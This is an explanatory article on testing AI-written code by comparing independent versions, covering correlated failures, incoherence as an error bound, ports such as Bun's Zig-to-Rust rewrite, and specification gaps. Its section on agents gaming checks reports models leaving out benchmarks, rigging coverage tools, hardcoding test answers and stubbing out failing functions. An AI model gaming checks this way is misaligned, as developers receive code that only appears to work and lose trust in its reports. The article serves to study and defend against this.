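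Their measure is the average failure rate of single programs divided by the average rate at which both programs in a pair fail on the same test. A ratio of 100 means that the second program fails on 1 in 100 of the tests that the first one fails, so the overlap c is at most 1%. For one problem, when single programs failed on 1 test in 20,000, independent failures would have given a ratio of 20,000. Pairs of AI-written programs had a ratio of about 4,800, but the ratio was 44,378 if one program was in C++ and the other in Java.

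Such high ratios don't necessarily mean that the faulty programs fail differently. To reach these low failure rates, Almeida and colleagues removed the less reliable programs, so most of those left were perfect. Suppose 1 program in 1,000 is faulty and all the faulty ones have the same fault. A second program chosen at random will almost always be perfect, so the ratio is 1,000. With so few faulty programs left, a single fault that happens to be missing from the Java programs can greatly change the result. Almeida and colleagues also advise caution about their most extreme figures.

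The same problem shows how one oversight can dominate the results. It gives two numbers and asks about the range between them. The 5,000 tests paired every first number from 1 to 100 with every second number from 1 to 50. On 3,725 of these tests, people's programs failed about 43% of the time, and programs from commercial models only 2.5%. The first number is larger in exactly 3,725 of the pairs, so many people had probably assumed that the smaller number came first. The problem had been online for years, and the commercial models' training data may have included discussions of this trap.

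The programming language made less difference to Ron and colleagues' programs because the mistake about circles was geometric, and geometry is the same in Rust as in Pascal. Changing the language is more likely to help with faults that depend on it, such as integers that overflow in C but not in Python.

Pairing an AI-written program with a human-written one usually worked best. On a divisibility problem, when single programs failed on 1 test in 100,000, the ratio was 119 for two AI-written programs, 212 for two human-written ones and 407 for one of each. Almeida and colleagues chose human programs that AI could not have influenced, so the advantage may shrink as more people write code with AI assistance.

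Another way to get more varied programs is to raise a model's temperature, which makes its choices more random. This made pairs of AI-written programs somewhat more diverse, but it also produced more broken programs. For the divisibility problem, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 at the lowest temperature to 1,964 at the highest. Temperature made no difference to pairs of one AI-written and one human-written program.

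### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

These three studies record only whether each program passed or failed, and don't compare one wrong output with another. Ron and colleagues count a vote as failed when at least two of three programs are wrong, whether or not the wrong outputs match. Nogueira and colleagues count the programs that pass a test, and Almeida and colleagues count the tests that both programs fail.

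The studies give only an upper limit on c, because two different wrong outputs still count as a discrepancy. The true value could be much lower for programs with long or varied outputs, but it probably isn't for Ron and colleagues' 18 programs. The main fault in those programs changes a true-or-false value, and fixed rules determine the remaining outputs from the fifteen conditions, so programs with only that fault should give identical wrong answers.

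In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two programs it writes for the task give different outputs on a random input. The model's error is the probability that one such program gives a wrong output.

If a task has only one right output for each input, two programs that disagree can't both be right. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities, which is twice the error. The error must therefore be at least half the incoherence, a bound that can be calculated without knowing the right outputs. If two programs disagree on 30% of inputs, for example, the model's error is at least 15%.

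Incoherence gives a lower bound on the error but no upper bound. Suppose a fraction e of a model's programs agree on a wrong output for each input, and the rest are right. Two programs then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e).

| Actual error e | Incoherence | Minimum error it proves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

An incoherence of 18% could come from a model that is nearly always right or one that is nearly always wrong.

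Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two collections of short Python tasks, MBPP with 426 tasks and HumanEval with 164. They had each model write ten programs per task and ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs. They measured the true error against the correct programs supplied with the tasks. The rank correlation between incoherence and error was 0.56 for MBPP and 0.69 for HumanEval, where 1 would mean that both put the tasks in the same order. Ranking the models by the share of tasks with any disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share with any error, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

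Comparison is less useful for deciding whether to trust the programs for a particular task. Disagreements revealed 69% of the faulty tasks in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. On tasks where no disagreement appeared, the average error was 19% for MBPP and 5% for HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks.

Valentin and colleagues also varied the number of programs and inputs for one model, GPT-4o. On MBPP, comparing two programs revealed 40% of the faulty tasks, comparing ten revealed 72%, and comparing fifty revealed 81%. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised the figure only from 68% to 74%. Most errors were therefore missed because the programs gave the same wrong answer, not because the errors were rare cases that needed more testing. The most effective remedy was to add a program that didn't share the error. A higher temperature also raised the share of faulty tasks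 revealed, from 54% to 81%.

Some of the agreement may come from ambiguous task descriptions. Ten programs can all follow one reasonable interpretation while the supplied answer follows another, and the study then counts all ten as wrong. Incoherence can also raise false alarms when a task allows several correct outputs, such as a list in any order.

The study sampled each model separately, so it doesn't show how often different models agree on a wrong answer. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) gives some evidence that they do. It compares ways of choosing one program from those that several models wrote. Choosing the program most similar to the others consistently gave poor results, because models often produced similar but incorrect programs, a problem the paper calls the "popularity trap". Choosing the least similar program worked substantially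 better.

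## AI-written code with no established counterpart

The researchers in the previous section could count errors because they had correct programs to compare with. A developer who asks an AI system for new software often has no such program, and must find or create a second program to compare the new one with. The options depend on where the new program comes from.

| New program | Possible second program | What a discrepancy proves | Who settles it |
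|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation of an old standard | Any existing implementation | At least one program is wrong, if the standard allows only one answer | Anyone who can read the standard, or its committee if the text is unclear |
| Port (a translation into another programming language) | The original, if it still runs | The port behaves differently from the original | The maintainers, who decide which behaviour to keep |
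| Program with a detailed written specification | Another program written from the same specification | A program has a bug, or the specification allows both answers | The specification's author |
| Program that exists only as a user's request | One that the developer creates for the purpose | A program has a bug, or the request leaves something open | The user |

CCC and JustHTML belong in the first row. Regehr describes JustHTML as a Python HTML parser that a coding agent wrote with the help of a large existing test suite. A tester can compare it with other HTML parsers and look up any disagreement in the HTML standard. The other three cases have no neutral authority like that standard.

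### Ports tested against their originals

A port is convenient to test because the tester can run the original on any input. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes a port of part of LibJS, the JavaScript engine of the Ladybird browser, from C++ to Rust. The ported part translates scripts into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine executes. Kling directed Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts, and they produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks.

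Kling required both versions to produce the same bytecode, byte for byte. Ladybird (2026) reported identical bytecode on 52,898 tests from test262, a JavaScript conformance suite, and on 12,461 of the project's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script.

Comparing bytecode can reveal an error that doesn't affect what a script prints in a particular test. But harmless differences also count as failures, so the Rust code has to imitate details such as how the C++ version allocates registers. Kling plans to simplify the code once the team is ready to retire the C++ version. If the simplified code produces different bytecode, the developers will have to compare scripts' results instead, which is a weaker test. Kling doesn't mention randomly generated scripts, and ordinary websites may rarely contain the odd combinations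 that make two programs differ.

*WFDB-x* (Sameni, 2026) describes a port that was also tested on random inputs. The original is a C package for reading and writing medical recordings such as electrocardiograms, and parts of it date from 1983. Claude Code translated it into seven languages under Sameni's direction. Each version had to match the C programs' output in 1,098 test cases, and a fuzzer then compared them on random recordings and command options.

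In the last round of corrections, the C++, Rust and Python versions each had to get through at least 2,000 random cases without a difference, and the other four through 600. This suggests a failure rate below about 0.15% for the first group and 0.5% for the second, on cases like those the fuzzer generates. The tests allowed one difference, in FLAC files. This compression format lets programs compress the same data in different ways, so Sameni compared the decompressed data instead of the files.

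The seven versions also agreed with each other, but this adds little evidence. Claude Code wrote the Python version first and used its structure for the others, so they could easily share a mistake.

### When the original is wrong

Comparing the port with the original shows only whether the two give the same results, which may be wrong. If a recording doesn't state its sampling frequency, the C package assumes 250 measurements per second. If the true figure is 500, heartbeats one second apart appear to be two seconds apart, and a pulse of 60 beats a minute becomes 30. A faithful port gives the same wrong pulse, and a differential test would report a corrected port as faulty.

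The C package can also lose data. Researchers mark events in a recording with annotations, and the package sorts these by time when it closes the file. If a program writes annotations for times 5, 0 and 3, in that order, the finished file contains only the first. Researchers use such annotations to judge software that detects heartbeats, so a missing one can distort their results.

Sameni dealt with these problems by separating deliberate changes from mistakes. The project patched a copy of the C programs to include the changes and used it to produce the expected results, so any remaining difference pointed to a bug. A "legacy mode" keeps the old behaviour for people who need to reproduce earlier results, and all seven versions matched the unpatched programs in 877 further cases. In 20 cases the C programs crashed or gave results that depended on the machine, so the project had to define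 the right result itself.

This method can miss errors because the patches and the ports come from the same project. A misunderstanding of how a changed feature should work could put the same error in the expected results and all seven ports. The ports also keep some accidental behavior of the C code by design. For example, when an input line ends too early, some of the C tools reuse values from an earlier line, and the ports do the same.

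### Bun's port from Zig to Rust

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. In May 2026, agents based on an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 ported its 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and works for its owner, Anthropic, published an account in July, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). It compares the two versions' speed and memory use on the same workloads, but describes no systematic comparison of their outputs on new inputs.

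The Rust version instead had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which works with either version because it is written in TypeScript. On Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Each test has a predefined expected result, so the suite could detect a change in behaviour only where someone had written a test for it. AI reviewers also compared the Rust code with the Zig code, but they did so by reading it.

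The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One of them affected text that began with a particular two-byte marker and had an odd number of bytes after it. The Zig version ignored the last byte, but the Rust version crashed. Half of all random lengths are odd, so a fuzzer that gave both versions text starting with this marker would probably have found the difference within seconds.

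Another regression involved a bug in the original Zig code, which could write one place past the end of a list. The agents copied the bug and also left in a placeholder number that lowered the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, so real projects began to reach the faulty code. Rust's check on list positions then stopped the program. Bun's Zig builds on macOS and Linux had no such check and would have silently overwritten other memory. Comparing the versions on a large enough project would have exposed both the placeholder and the old bug.

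Since adopting the port, Bun's team has fuzzed all its parsers around the clock. The first 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes.

### Five versions of one specification

*Jas* (Hickey, 2026) describes a new drawing program with a specification of about 23,000 lines. Over seven weeks of evenings, Hickey used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to produce versions in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python, and a less complete one for web browsers. The specification describes the program's panels, menus and behaviour in YAML, a structured text format. Each version reads the specification at startup and builds the user interface from it.

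Hickey tested the versions mostly by hand, working through numbered lists of actions in each one. The panel for choosing colours alone had 98 such scenarios. It produced these disagreements among the four main versions:

| Action | How the versions differed | What the specification now requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lower a green's saturation to zero, then raise it | Python and Rust reset the hue, so the colour came back red | Keep the hue |
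| Raise black ink to 100%, then lower it | Three versions set the other inks to zero | Keep the other inks |
| Choose a "web-safe" colour, which allows only multiples of 51 | The versions rounded at different moments, and two saved wrong values | Save the rounded value that the user sees |
| Type a colour code and press OK | Python restored the old colour | Use the newly typed value |
| Drag a slider | Two versions added every colour along the way to the list of recent colours | Add only the final colour |

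Most of these are gaps in the specification. For example, it didn't define what should happen to the hue of a grey, so neither behaviour broke a rule until Hickey chose one. A majority vote could not have replaced Hickey's judgement, because only one of the four versions kept the other inks, and Hickey judged that version to be right. The lost colour code looks more like an ordinary bug, although Hickey also treats it as a gap.

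Hickey found that comparing two versions revealed most of the gaps. A third version exposed some subtler ones, and further versions mainly confirmed that earlier corrections had reached every port. This is a developer's impression, as Hickey doesn't report how many gaps each additional version revealed.

The comparison could have missed several kinds of error. All the versions use the same 12,500-line interpreter for reading the specification, or a translation of it, so a bug there could affect all of them. A wrong rule in the specification gives the same wrong behaviour in every version. Hickey also concedes that the AI-written versions share habits from the model's training. Manual testing covers far fewer cases than a fuzzer, and Hickey judged by eye whether the versions looked alike. Nobody planted known errors to see how many the comparison would miss.

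Jones concluded from Hickey's paper that the question was now whether the specification was correct, rather than the code. Comparing versions can also help with checking the specification. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving a specification to two engineers or two language models and checking whether their programs behave alike. Any difference in visible behaviour points to an ambiguity that the specification's author should remove.

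Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose a specification doesn't say how to sort a list of customers, and five agents all sort it by surname. The versions match because the agents share a habit, but the specification still has a gap. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) argues for a control group of agents that receive no specification. If the control group makes the same choice, the original agents' agreement provides no information about the specification. After making this comparison, the paper concludes that agreement among current models isn't on its own a reliable measure of a specification's quality.

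### Programs that exist only as a request

Many users give an AI system a few sentences and no specification. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) discusses one such request, from the HumanEval collection. The program receives two words and must check whether the second word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs in the first. The study collected ten specifications of this task in each of two formal languages.

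Eight of the ten agreed in one language, and all ten agreed in the other. But when the second word was empty, one of the two dominant specifications required "true" and the other "false". The agreement within each language had hidden this open question. Testing can't answer it, because the request doesn't mention empty words, but the discrepancy shows the user exactly what to decide.

For errors in the code itself, a developer can ask for a slow and simple version to check the fast one. Suppose a hotel wants to know the largest number of rooms it needs on any night of the year. Each booking gives the day a guest arrives and the day the guest leaves. An AI system might write these two functions in Python:

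```python
def rooms_plain(bookings):
    most = 0
    for day in range(1, 366):
        used = 0
        for arrive, leave in bookings:
            if arrive <= day <= leave:
                used += 1
        most = max(most, used)
    return most

def rooms_fast(bookings):
    events = []
    for arrive, leave in bookings:
        events.append((arrive, 1))
        events.append((leave + 1, -1))
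    events.sort(key=lambda event: event[0])
    used = most = 0
    for day, change in events:
        used += change
        most = max(most, used)
    return most
```

The plain version counts the bookings for every day separately. With 10,000 bookings, this takes 3.65 million checks. The fast version sorts the 20,000 arrivals and departures by day and keeps a running count.

A tester gives both functions the same random bookings, and they soon disagree:

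| Bookings | Plain | Fast | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 3, then days 4 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Days 4 to 6, then days 1 to 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Days 1 to 3, then days 3 to 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, the fast version counts the arrival on day 4 before it subtracts the earlier guest, because it sorts only by day and leaves events on the same day in list order. Replacing the sorting line with `events.sort()` puts each day's departures before its arrivals and removes the discrepancy.

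The third row shows an error that both functions share because of a misread requirement. A guest who leaves on day 3 doesn't need a room that night, so one room is enough for both bookings, but both functions count the day of departure as a night. After the repair to the sorting line, they agree on every valid set of bookings, so comparing them on random tests can't reveal the mistake.

The hotel's manager could catch the error by working through one example. A metamorphic test would also catch it by checking that the number of rooms stays the same when one stay from day 1 to day 5 is replaced with two stays, from day 1 to day 3 and from day 3 to day 5. But a tester who had misread the requirement in the same way probably wouldn't think of this test. A separate model given the hotel's original request might implement it correctly, but one given the existing code will probably copy the error.

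### Two modes and opposed checks

A tester can also compare two modes of one program, as Falcon did with the settings of SMT solvers. The C package that Sameni ported reads a recording one moment at a time. The ported versions keep this method and add a faster one that reads many moments at once. Random tests check that both methods return the same data, with the slower one as the reference because it closely follows the original code.

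Running Bun's debug and release builds on the same project could have revealed another of its regressions, even if the Zig version no longer existed. Developers use debug builds while they work and give users the faster release builds. The agents had put a necessary function call inside a Rust check that exists only in debug builds, so the release build skipped the call and page updates sometimes failed during web development. Sumner notes that debug builds worked correctly.

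Regehr describes a different substitute, a pair of checks that push a program in opposite directions. His example is a compiler analysis that works out, before code runs, which bits of a number are certain to be 0 or 1. The analysis must be sound, meaning every bit it reports is correct, and should be precise, meaning it reports as many bits as it can.

Suppose x and y are two-bit numbers, with "?" marking an unknown bit. If x is ?0, it is 0 or 2, and if y is ?1, it is 1 or 3. Keeping only the last two bits of each sum, x + y can be 1 or 3, which is 01 or 11 in binary. The best answer is therefore ?1, which covers both sums and keeps the bit they share. The answer ?? is sound but useless, and a check for soundness alone would accept it for every operation. The answer 01 has more known bits, so a check that only counted known bits would rank it above ?1, but it is wrong when the sum is 3.

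Regehr gave Codex one tool that verifies soundness and another that measures precision. Codex then wrote better analysis functions than he had seen in any real compiler or in his own group's earlier research. The functions were sometimes long, since neither tool measured length, but Regehr thought a size limit would be easy to add. Using tools to check soundness and precision also suits static analysers, which Cuoq and his colleagues had given up comparing with each other.

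### Regehr's case for automatic checks

Generalising from such examples, Regehr argues that developers can't trust a coding agent with any choice it could make badly, so they should remove as many of these choices as possible. For every quality that matters, the agent should have an "executable oracle", a program that checks its work. A single test case is a weak oracle, and a generator such as Csmith is a much stronger one because it can produce a vast number of test cases.

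Performance also needs checking, with tools such as profilers, which show where a program spends its time. Regehr suggests that the agent get the program working correctly before making it faster. He also recommends measuring code coverage to find code that never runs, but warns against simply telling an agent to increase coverage. The agent could presumably do so by writing tests that run many lines but check nothing.

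Regehr wants the tools to be fast and to report a short counterexample, not just a failure. Agents often stop slow tools too early or wait for ones that will never finish. If a tool is missing, an agent may write its own replacement, and the developer can no longer be sure what the check covers. Regehr advises watching an agent use the tools successfully several times before leaving it to work alone.

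Regehr's evidence comes from a handful of projects rather than a controlled experiment. CCC and the analysis functions support his argument about correctness, but he says he is speculating when he predicts that a suitable check would have made CCC produce faster code.

### Agents that game the checks

An agent can satisfy a check without doing the work. Regehr has seen language models leave out inconvenient benchmarks, rig the tool that measures code coverage, and write the answers to particular tests directly into a program. When Sumner told Claude to make all the parts of Bun compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. It also added long comments to justify its workarounds, so he told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

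New random inputs make memorised answers useless, but an agent could still make a port match the original by having it call the original. Sameni ruled this out by forbidding every version to use the C library or another language. Sameni also forbade Claude Code to change a test or its expected result to make a version pass. If Claude Code suspected that an expected result was wrong, it had to report the evidence. Sumner checked by hand that Bun's tests were really running.

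Cheating is harder still when a shortcut that passes one check fails another. In the hotel example, a supposedly fast function that secretly called the plain one would pass every comparison of results but fail a time limit too short for the plain one.

### Qualities that automatic checks miss

Regehr knows of no good automatic check for software architecture. The agent that wrote JustHTML passed the tests but structured the code poorly, and the developer had to guide it through a reorganisation. Ports avoid part of this problem by keeping the original's design. Sumner reports that Bun's developers find the Rust code very similar to the Zig code they knew.

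Unnecessary complexity is also hard to detect. Regehr asked an agent for a small addition to LLVM, and the agent's code included an elaborate mechanism for coordinating parallel tasks, although it ran only one task at a time. The addition could have passed any test of its output. He expects graphical interfaces to need human judgement as well. This fits Hickey's experience, where manual testing took up more of the remaining development time than writing either the specification or the code.

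Fuzzers find many security flaws, but they may miss others, such as misuse of a cryptographic library. In March 2026, Regehr concluded that AI-written code was generally unsuitable where security or maintainability mattered. Anthropic has nevertheless used the Rust version of Bun in Claude Code since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. This is encouraging for ports, but it is weaker evidence about entirely new programs, which have no existing design to follow and no test suite that developers built up over years of use.
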